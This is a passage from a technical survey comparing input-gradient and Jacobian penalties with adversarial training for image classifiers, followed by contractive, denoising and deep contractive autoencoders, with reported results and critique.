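Jakubovitz and Giryes's penalty did less well against an attack that alters one pixel at a time, and on MNIST the input-gradient penalty did better against that attack. They suggest that this is because their penalty limits the effect of changes with a small ℓ2 length, whereas the attack minimises the number of altered pixels.

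These results probably overstate the benefit of the Jacobian penalty. DeepFool can miss the shortest route to the decision boundary, so the distances are upper estimates, and none of the tests used PGD. The adversarial training in the comparison was also weak, since it increased the distance on CIFAR-10 by less than 2%. The table does support the ranking of the penalties, because the same attack was used to test all of them. The input-gradient penalty came last on both data sets. That fits its known weakness, which is that a network can shrink the gradient of its loss just by becoming more confident.

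### Do penalties and adversarial training trace the same curve?

For small budgets, the linear approximation predicts that a gradient penalty and adversarial training should produce almost the same network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 with a network of six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained it in six ways:

- with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient
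- with a penalty on its ℓ2 norm
- on a mixture of clean images and one-step ℓ∞ attacks
- on a mixture of clean images and one-step ℓ2 attacks
- with 7-step PGD attacks
- with the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

Each method was repeated at many strengths, and every network's clean accuracy was plotted against its vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted label an attack could change.

The two gradient penalties and all three kinds of adversarial training gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a much worse one at high strengths. A network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever method had trained it. The choice of norm in the penalty hardly mattered, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms stayed proportional to each other across the networks, so reducing one reduced the other.

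The attack's budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The loss curves little over such a short distance, so the theory predicts that the two methods will agree. The experiment confirms this, but it can't show whether they also agree at 8/255.

### ReLU networks at larger budgets

Finlay and Oberman tested larger perturbation budgets. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, estimated by finite differences, and compared it with a network trained by 7-step adversarial training.

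| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% |

With λ = 1, the penalty cut the error at 2/255 from 70.8% to 18.5%, and training took less than half as long as adversarial training. But at 8/255, the penalized network's error was 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the network adversarially trained for perturbations of that size. Finlay and Oberman put the gap at about 5 points in their text, but that figure fits the network they adversarially trained at 2/255, whose error at 8/255 was 53.9%.

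The network trained at 2/255 is the more informative comparison. It had lower errors than the strongly penalised network on clean images and at both budgets. For ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty's only advantage over training at 2/255 was speed.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the network with the strongest penalty was the most robust. Its average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255 and 0.12 for the ordinary one. However, the penalised network was trained for ℓ2 attacks, while the adversarially trained networks were trained for ℓ∞ attacks. It also misclassified 20.3% of clean images. A weaker penalty, λ = 0.1, reduced the clean error to 8.0% but also reduced the average distance to 0.63. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 did slightly better on both measures, with a clean error of 6.2% and an average distance of 0.66.

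Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet with the squared ℓ2 penalty. They reported top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable labels.

| Training | Clean top-5 error | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.7% | 70.6% | 97.5% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% |

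At 8/255 the penalty was almost useless, even by this lenient measure. The test was somewhat unfair, because 8/255 is twice the usual ImageNet budget and a squared ℓ1 penalty would have suited ℓ∞ attacks better. But even at 2/255, the network misclassified more than half of the images. The penalty did help against ℓ2 attacks, raising the average distance to an adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75. These results were not compared with an adversarially trained ImageNet network, because training one would have taken too long.

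### A transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain penalty five years later. Their network was a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that compares image patches within small windows. They started from an ordinarily trained copy and trained it for another 100 passes through ImageNet, minimising

0.8 J + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇_x J‖₁,

where J is the cross-entropy, ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225. Dividing by σ converts the budget to the network's own input scale, since the program divides pixel values by σ before the network receives them. The first-order equivalence with training on attacked images alone would give both terms the same weight, so this penalty is 1.5 times as strong.

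| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial training, 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

The penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time, without training on any adversarial images. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images. This evidence is much stronger than that from earlier studies because the comparison used a large data set, AutoAttack and a competitive recipe for adversarial training.

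The gap between the two methods widens with the budget, from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, it stayed below ten points up to 32/255. The comparison may favour the penalty at small budgets, because the adversarially trained network was trained on perturbations of 4/255. One trained at 1/255 or 2/255 might have done better at those budgets, as Finlay and Oberman's did on CIFAR-10.

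One-step adversarial training, an alternative that needs less compute, broke down in this setting. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same transformer using FGSM with a random start, after 57 epochs it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Even just before the breakdown, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network.

The remaining gap to multi-step adversarial training probably comes from curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how far the loss deviates from a straight line between random points within the perturbation budget. Both robust networks deviated far less than the ordinary one, but the penalised network's average deviation was still more than twice that of the adversarially trained one. A penalty computed only at clean images cannot directly correct this.

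Computing the penalty at attacked images corrects this problem, but it requires running the attack as well. One extra pass of this kind raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered its clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%. The penalty therefore adds very little robustness once a network has had adversarial training. For the penalised network, computing the penalty at images with random noise raised robust accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

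### Smooth activation functions

The objective was nearly the same as in earlier work, so something else must explain the better result. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected the activation function. Earlier studies had mostly used ReLUs, while Swin transformers use the GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The slope of a GELU changes gradually, unlike that of a ReLU.

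They tested this idea on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

1. Take a trained network and replace its ReLUs with GELUs or with SiLUs, another smooth function. This alone reduces clean accuracy to 0%.
2. Train each version for three passes to repair it. Give the ReLU version the same treatment.
3. Copy each network, and train one copy with the gradient penalty and the other with 3-step adversarial training, for 50 passes each.

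| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by about 23 percentage points with the penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. Under the penalty, the ReLU network did not learn to classify even clean images well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the ReLU network's gradients, because of which gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty.

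This experiment is well controlled because only the activation function differed within each column. It doesn't show that penalties are useless for all ReLU networks, since Finlay and Oberman's penalty made ReLU networks much more robust on CIFAR-10. Their finite-difference estimate may have helped, because it can register kinks that an exact gradient misses. Still, the result is a good reason to discount the poor ImageNet results of 2019 as evidence about smooth networks.

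Robustness also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed a low initial learning rate of 0.00001 and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training, and with a non-adaptive optimiser or a higher initial rate, performance collapsed even in smooth networks. Poor optimisation may therefore explain some earlier failures.

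### The price of a stronger penalty

Up to a point, a stronger penalty increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied λ in the objective (2 − λ)J + λ(ε/σ)‖∇_x J‖₁, starting from the value of 1.2 used above. Raising λ to 1.4 increased the transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 percentage points, to 52.48%, and lowered its clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. This was the highest robust accuracy at any value they tried, but it was still 3.6 points below that of adversarial training.

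Too strong a penalty makes the network insensitive even to the object in the picture. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their SVHN networks with the strongest penalties were as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, but performed poorly on both. They tested many values of the penalty strength λ and chose the one with the best accuracy on transferred attacks, provided that the network kept at least 97% of its normal accuracy on clean images.

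Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar limit for both gradient penalties and adversarial training. Moderate strengths of either method reduced accuracy on clean inputs almost not at all. Past a certain strength, accuracy fell quickly, while many adversarial perturbations were still too faint for a person to see.

They also found that stopping training early is a mild defence, because input gradients on the test images keep growing late in training, but it sacrifices the last few points of clean accuracy.

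The timing of the penalty makes a smaller difference. Jakubovitz and Giryes got slightly better results on MNIST when they added the Jacobian penalty after ordinary training than when they applied it from the start. Clean accuracy was 98.44% instead of 98.35%, and DeepFool had to change the image by 34.2% of its length instead of 32.9%.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against those of adversarial training, which also lowers clean accuracy. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with each method and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255.

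| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.38% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.74% | 46.66% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training, 3-step PGD | 69.81% | 48.85% | 42.05% |

The penalised network's robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower, but its clean accuracy was 8 points higher, so it may be the better choice for a system that rarely faces attacks.

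### Image-like gradients

The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise when displayed as a picture. In a robust network it often resembles the input image, with the largest values along the outlines of objects. Compared with attacks on an ordinary network, changes that fool a robust one also tend to make the picture look more like the wrong class to people.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this on 11 people. Each person saw 30 altered digits, all of which had fooled the networks they were made for, and named the two most plausible labels for each digit. For this study they penalised a slightly different gradient, which measures how quickly the network's predictions move towards or away from complete uncertainty.

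| Response | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person chose the attacker's label | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: person chose the attacker's label | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person named the attacker's label as their first or second choice, or found the image unrecognisable. By this standard, more of the penalised networks' mistakes were reasonable than the ordinary network's. But the study was small, and the p-values for the differences were 0.07 and 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

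Some of these examples are arguably not adversarial. If an attack turns a 0 into something people read as a 6, the network's output should change. Accuracy figures that count such changes as errors understate the network's performance.

An image-like gradient could be a cause of robustness or only a by-product. To test this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained for image-like gradients without penalising the gradient's size. They first measured how closely gradients follow edges by correlating the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the local edge strength. The correlation was −0.44 in an ordinary Swin transformer, whose gradient was therefore larger in flat areas, and +0.57 in both the penalised and the adversarially trained transformers.

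They then trained a transformer with a new term in its objective:

1. Pick a class at random, favouring those that the network considers likely for the image.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels.
3. Compute an edge map of the image by adding the squares of its horizontal and vertical derivatives.
4. Reward a high cosine similarity between the gradient and the edge map. This depends only on the gradient's direction, so making the gradient longer or shorter has no effect on it.

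The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The AutoAttack accuracy is about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, even though the training term used no attacks and did not penalize gradient size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

The evidence for a causal effect is good, but the claim is worded too strongly. Two close variants of the method gave no robustness. The first aligned the gradient of the loss with the edges, and training made no progress. The second aligned only the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel. Training succeeded and the gradient's size followed the edges, but its sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels. So a gradient can follow the outlines of an object without making the network robust. The version that did give robustness also made the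 gradient smooth, and smoothness may be what matters. Training could also have reduced the gradient's norm, since nothing held it fixed.

Other features of robust gradients do seem to be by-products. The adversarially trained transformer had many more gradient entries close to zero than the penalised one, nearly all of them in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on green to imitate this. Robust accuracy fell slightly, from 51.66% to 51.38%, and so did clean accuracy.

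Ganz and colleagues had earlier trained networks to have gradients that resembled typical images of each class. This improved robustness on small data sets but helped only a little on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Using edges instead worked better on the full ImageNet, perhaps because edges come from the image itself and require no model of what a class looks like.

### Robustness on new images

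Training penalises the gradient only at the training images, and gradients are usually larger elsewhere. Wu and Li published the first theoretical guarantee for this problem in December 2024. It limits how much larger the penalised loss, which approximately bounds the loss under attack, can be on new images than on the training set.

Their answer uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. A family that can fit anything gives no assurance about new data. For ℓ∞ attacks, the main term in their bound on the complexity of the ordinary loss is proportional to

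r √(P/n),

where r is the average over the training images of the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian, P is the number of weights and n is the number of training images. The complexity of the penalty itself has a bound of the same form. Networks with smaller Jacobians should therefore generalise better, both with and without an attack.

The bound is far too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. Wu and Li's test network had about 110,000 weights and 1,000 training images, and its lowest average Jacobian norm was 76.7. With their constants, the bound on the gap in loss exceeds 10,000, while guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. The theory is useful mainly for showing which quantities ought to matter.

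Wu and Li's experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect. They trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits and attacked it with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

| Penalty strength | Average Jacobian norm | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,289 | 89.5% | 84.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.001 | 138.9 | 92.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
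| 0.005 | 76.7 | 92.8% | 99.7% | 88.7% |

The penalty improved clean accuracy here, but not on ImageNet. With so few training images, discouraging sensitivity to small changes probably helps the network ignore accidental details of individual digits. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank from 14.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Under ℓ2 attacks, the gap grew from 12.6 to 13.3 points, then fell to 11.3 with a stronger penalty. The test was easy, because the attack budget was about an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on MNIST in 2014.

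### Robust training without input gradients

Gradient penalties and adversarial training both differentiate the network with respect to its input. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, show that a ReLU network can become more robust without this step. Their method uses information that is already available when the network classifies an image:

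1. At each layer, subtract the units' values before the ReLU from their values after it. If the values before were (2, −3), the ReLU gives (2, 0) and the difference is (0, 3).
2. Pass this difference through the remaining layers as if they had no ReLUs. The result is a possible shift in the logits.
3. Multiply the shift by a random number between −1 and 1, and add it to the network's actual logits.
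4. Penalise the network if the shifted logits no longer agree with its own prediction.

Sending the same differences backwards through the earlier layers gives a few directions in the space of images. The MNIST network in the study had seven such directions, in a space of 784 dimensions. Johnson and Rim checked that these directions matter by removing them from AutoAttack's perturbations. The attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, whereas removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

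This table compares the trained networks under AutoAttack. Each ℓ2 budget is a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, and the three defended networks were trained for a budget of 0.075.

| Budget | Ordinary | No input gradients | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| ℓ2, 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
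| ℓ2, 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞, 0.15 | 0% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

Johnson and Rim regard the match at small budgets as their main result, but the ordinary network also has 98.63% accuracy at 0.02, which leaves very little for any defence to improve. The results at 0.075 and above are more informative. There the method gives substantial protection but falls steadily behind adversarial training, much as gradient penalties do and for a similar reason. The directions describe the network near the clean image and become less accurate as the attack moves away from it.

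The method took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD training and a predicted 13.4 seconds for 3-step PGD training. Training with 3-step PGD gave more robustness at all but the smallest perturbation budgets, so the new method has no clear practical advantage yet. Johnson and Rim do not claim that it would work on larger images.

### Penalties for stable explanations

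Researchers also use input gradients to explain a network's decisions, by making a picture, called an attribution, of which pixels affected the answer most. An attacker can often change the attribution completely with a small perturbation, which makes it worthless as an explanation. Attributions made from the input gradient change quickly where the loss curves sharply, so most remedies penalise curvature or use adversarial training.

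Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that an explicit curvature penalty makes training about four times slower. They propose training with a larger learning rate instead, which takes less compute. Large steps tend to move the weights from narrow valleys in the loss to flatter regions. They prove that a larger learning rate also lowers the expected curvature with respect to the input, under simplifying assumptions that include a smooth loss and training that is close to convergence.

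On ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, this gave competitive accuracy and more stable attributions with almost no extra computation, though the explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy. Attributions made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how much each patch draws on the others, were not reliably more stable.

A stable attribution does not imply a robust label. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient of the score is the same for every image, so an attacker cannot change it, but the label is still easy to change if that gradient is large. Mehrpanah and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about curvature and don't show that a larger learning rate could replace a gradient penalty as a defence.

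### Comparison with current adversarial training

Adversarial training is still the standard against which researchers measure new defences, as Johnson and Rim noted in August 2026, and it has consistently withstood attacks designed to break it. Its best results are now far above those in most comparisons with gradient penalties.

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of RobustBench models had a robust accuracy of about 75% at 8/255, nearly twice that of the penalised network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained. Most of this difference cannot come from the penalty, because their adversarially trained network of the same design reached only 42.05%. A network's design and the rest of its training evidently matter much more than the choice between a gradient penalty and adversarial training. None of these studies applied a gradient penalty to a network as strong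 as the current leaders, so how far such a penalised network would fall behind them is unknown.

Penalties compare better on ImageNet. The penalised Swin transformer had above-average clean and robust accuracy among the ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison. But it was not the best even in 2024, when a larger Swin transformer with adversarial training had 59.56% robust and 78.53% clean accuracy.

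## What do these ideas mean for autoencoders?

An autoencoder turns an image x into a list of hidden features f(x), called the code, and then turns the code into a reconstruction r(x) = g(f(x)). Because an autoencoder has no label to flip, an attacker tries to move the code or the reconstruction as far as possible, or to move it towards that of a chosen target image. The Jacobian of f or r determines how far a small change to x can move the code or the reconstruction, much as the input gradient determines how much such a change can raise a classifier's loss.

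### How far a small change moves the output

When an attacker adds δ to the image, the code changes by about J_f δ and the reconstruction by about J_r δ, where J_f is the Jacobian of the encoder and J_r is the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder. By the chain rule, J_r = J_g J_f, where J_g is the Jacobian of the decoder.

To first order, the damage is ‖Jδ‖₂. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, it is at most ε times the largest singular value of J, the greatest factor by which J can stretch a vector. Suppose an encoder takes two pixel values and its Jacobian has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 0.1). A change of 0.1 to the first pixel moves the code by 0.5, while the same change to the second moves it by 0.01. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, here 25.01, so penalizing it also limits the largest singular value.

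An autoencoder's output gets worse gradually as the change to its input grows, whereas a classifier's label stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary. Robust accuracy therefore has no direct equivalent for autoencoders, so researchers either report how far the output moved or choose a distance beyond which the output counts as a failure.

An attack that pushes the code away from its original position cannot start at the original image, because the gradient of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² is approximately 2J_fᵀJ_f δ, which is zero when δ is zero. Attackers therefore begin with a little random noise. Each gradient step then enlarges the part of δ along the right singular vector with the largest singular value the most, so δ gradually turns towards the direction that changes the code most.

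### The gradient of the reconstruction loss

It might seem natural to defend an autoencoder with the same penalty as a classifier, on the gradient of its loss with respect to the input. The usual loss is L(x) = ‖r(x) − x‖², the squared length of the reconstruction error. The error r(x) − x has the Jacobian J_r − I, where I is the identity matrix, so the chain rule gives

∇_x L = 2(J_r − I)ᵀ(r(x) − x).

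The gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to the input contains the reconstruction error as a factor, so it is zero whenever the reconstruction is perfect, however sensitive the encoder is. For example, an autoencoder for a single number could have an encoder that multiplies by 1,000 and a decoder that divides by 1,000. Its loss and gradient would be zero everywhere, but changing the input by 0.01 would change the code by 10.

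A penalty on this gradient therefore does not penalize sensitivity. Training can reduce the gradient by improving the reconstruction, just as a classifier can shrink the gradient of its cross-entropy by becoming more confident.

The formula above compares each reconstruction with the input that produced it. If the comparison is instead always with the original image, even after the input changes, the gradient at that image is 2J_rᵀ(r(x) − x), which also vanishes when the reconstruction is perfect. Limiting sensitivity therefore requires penalizing a Jacobian directly.

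### Contractive autoencoders

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, introduced such a penalty two years before the first report of adversarial examples in deep networks. They wanted features that would help a classifier and reasoned that good features should hardly change when the input changes slightly. A contractive autoencoder minimises

L(x, r(x)) + λ‖J_f(x)‖_F², summed over the training images.

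For an encoder with one layer of sigmoid units, the penalty has a simple formula. Unit i outputs h_i, the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the pixels, and the slope of a sigmoid is h_i(1 − h_i). The derivative of h_i with respect to pixel j is therefore h_i(1 − h_i)W_ij, where W_ij is the weight. Squaring and adding gives

‖J_f(x)‖_F² = Σ_i (h_i(1 − h_i))² Σ_j W_ij².

This takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error, and it needs no double backpropagation.

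The formula shows two ways to lower the penalty. One is to shrink the weights. This is the only way in a linear encoder, where the penalty is ordinary weight decay. The other is to saturate the units by pushing their outputs close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. A unit with weights (3, 4) contributes 1.56 to the penalty when its output is 0.5, but only 0.056 when its output is 0.95.

Saturation gives less protection than the smaller penalty suggests. An input change of length 0.59 is enough to bring that unit from 0.95 back to 0.5, where it is steepest. The penalty measures the slope only at the training image, so it misses steeper slopes nearby, just as an input-gradient penalty on a classifier does.

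Rifai and colleagues measured how contraction changes with distance. They took pairs of inputs increasingly far apart and divided the distance between their codes by the distance between the inputs. In most of their other models this ratio fell with distance, because more units saturated. In the contractive autoencoder it rose at first and peaked at about the greatest distance between two training images. The contraction was therefore strongest near the training images, where training had imposed it.

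#### The tension with reconstruction

The penalty alone would produce an encoder that gives every image the same code. The reconstruction loss prevents this, because the decoder produces the same output for two images if their codes are identical.

The compromise depends on direction. Images of real objects vary in a limited number of ways, such as by shifting or rotating, and the encoder has to register these variations to reconstruct the images. It can ignore changes that never occur in the data. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) therefore expect the derivatives to stay large along the directions in which the data vary and to become small in other directions. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the contractive autoencoder of Rifai and colleagues did have fewer large singular values than the models they compared it to.

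A penalty on input gradients can suppress an autoencoder's response to changes that look like noise. But an autoencoder that reconstructs well must still respond to changes that turn one plausible image into another, which limits how much the penalty can protect against an attacker.

#### Why the weights are tied

Rifai and colleagues used the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix as the decoder's weight matrix. Without this constraint, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstructions. For example, if both halves are linear, dividing the encoder's weights by ten and multiplying the decoder's by ten divides each entry of J_f by ten and the penalty by a hundred, but leaves every reconstruction unchanged. An attack on the reconstruction would then do exactly as much damage as before.

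With tied weights, shrinking the encoder also shrinks the decoder, which makes the reconstruction worse. If the weights are untied, the decoder may magnify whatever the encoder has shrunk, so a small J_f is weak evidence of robustness.

#### Classification results

To test the features, Rifai and colleagues initialized a classifier with each encoder's weights, using one hidden layer of 1,000 units, then trained it with labels. The table gives the Jacobian norms and the shares of saturated units before the training with labels. A unit counts as saturated if its output is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

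| Starting point | MNIST test error | Jacobian norm | Saturated units | Grey CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | 1.14% | 0.000073 | 86% | 47.86% |
| Denoising autoencoder, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.000086 | 18% | 54.81% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 0.00025 | 79% | not reported |
| Denoising autoencoder, pixels set to 0 | 1.57% | 0.00079 | 68% | 49.03% |
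| Autoencoder with weight decay | 1.68% | 0.00050 | 13% | 55.03% |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.78% | 0.00175 | 50% | 55.47% |

(A restricted Boltzmann machine is an older model that also learns features without labels.)

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error on both data sets, though it beat Gaussian denoising on MNIST by only 0.04 percentage points. Models with smaller Jacobians mostly gave better classifiers.

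Another comparison used seven harder tasks, such as classifying rotated digits or digits on photographic backgrounds. Two stacked contractive layers had a lower error rate than every three-layer rival on four of them, though one of those leads was well within the margin of error. On digits with noisy backgrounds, the contractive layers had an error rate of 10.90%, much worse than the 6.73% for a stack of Boltzmann machines.

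All these errors were measured on images without adversarial perturbations, so they are evidence that contraction helps a classifier generalise, but not that it makes the classifier robust to adversarial examples.

### The link to denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder receives an image with added noise and learns to reproduce the clean original. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, showed that this is approximately another Jacobian penalty. The argument is Bishop's, with the reconstruction as the network's output. Gaussian noise v with variance η² in every pixel value changes the reconstruction error from r(x) − x to about r(x) − x + J_r v. Averaged over the noise, the squared length of this error is

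‖r(x) − x‖² + η²‖J_r(x)‖_F².

There is also a curvature term, as in Bishop's result, and it shrinks as the reconstruction improves. Alain and Bengio proved that the formula holds in the limit of small noise, provided the reconstruction approaches the input as the noise goes to zero.

The noise in a denoising autoencoder penalises J_r, the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder, while a contractive autoencoder penalises only J_f, the Jacobian of the encoder. Since J_r = J_g J_f, where J_g is the Jacobian of the decoder, denoising can succeed with a sensitive encoder if the decoder is insensitive enough. Rifai and colleagues preferred to penalise J_f because they intended to discard the decoder and keep the features. J_r is the relevant matrix for an attack on the reconstruction, and scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor does not shrink it.

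The penalty's effect on each direction is easiest to see when the data follow a normal distribution. If the images vary along some direction with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation η, the best denoiser multiplies deviations in that direction by s²/(s² + η²). With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 for s = 1, 0.5 for s = 0.1, and about 0.01 for s = 0.01. The denoiser therefore keeps most of the variation in directions where the images vary a lot and removes most of it where they vary little.

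Alain and Bengio proved that, for data in general, the best reconstruction is approximately x + η²∇log p(x), where p is the probability density of the data. A well-trained denoiser therefore moves an image slightly towards more probable images, so it might remove adversarial changes.

The result depends on training the autoencoder to reproduce the clean image. *NAE* (2026) analyses training in which the autoencoder must instead reproduce the perturbed image, including its noise. For noise of equal variance in every direction, the penalty becomes η²‖I − J_r‖_F², which pushes the Jacobian towards the identity matrix instead of towards zero. The autoencoder then learns to reproduce small changes in its input, so adding noise to the input does not by itself make the reconstruction resist such changes.

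### Deep contractive networks

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to use these ideas as a defence. They first placed an autoencoder in front of an MNIST classifier to clean its input. The autoencoder had learned to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to leave ordinary digits unchanged.

The autoencoder cut the error rate on existing adversarial examples from 99.9% to 2.3% for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and from 100% to 2.6% for a convolutional network. An autoencoder trained on one network's adversarial examples also cleaned most of those made for other networks. Even one trained only with Gaussian noise cut the smaller network's error to 5.0%.

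Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together, as a single network. The average distortion needed to fool the smaller network was now 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone. For the convolutional network it was 0.038, compared with 0.095. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could therefore succeed with a smaller change than if it had not been there. (These values appear to be root-mean-square changes per pixel, although the paper's formula has no square root.)

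They suggested that the autoencoder had weaknesses of its own because it had learned without any knowledge of the classifier's task. Their remedy was to move the contractive penalty into the classifier. Ideally, training would penalise the Jacobian of the final output y with respect to the image x. They considered this too expensive to compute, so their deep contractive network penalises each layer separately:

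J + Σ_j λ_j ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖_F,

where J is the classification loss, h_j is the output of layer j, and h_0 is the image. The Jacobian of each layer has a simple formula, as in a contractive autoencoder.

The layer-wise penalty is stricter than the ideal one. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and blocks its second, and the next layer blocks its first input and multiplies its second by 10. Nothing passes through both layers, so the full Jacobian is zero, but each layer's Jacobian has a norm of 10. The penalty therefore discourages some harmless networks, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it limits what a network can learn.

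| Network | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, contractive | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder features with a classifier | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The penalty increased the distortion needed to fool the networks by 8% to 27%, but the attack still succeeded on every image. The increase was smallest for the network built on autoencoder features. That network had also been the most resistant without the penalty, as was a similar model in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

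Adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training is simpler and did nearly as well. It raised the larger network's distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, with the same 2.0% clean error as the contractive version. Combining the contractive penalty with input noise gave a distortion of 0.108 and a clean error of 2.2%.

The attack was a simplified form of the original L-BFGS method that used one value of the constant c for each network instead of searching for a value for each image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since. These results are therefore an early sign that the penalty helps a little, but later tests of Jacobian penalties on classifiers are better evidence.

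### Attacks on variational autoencoders

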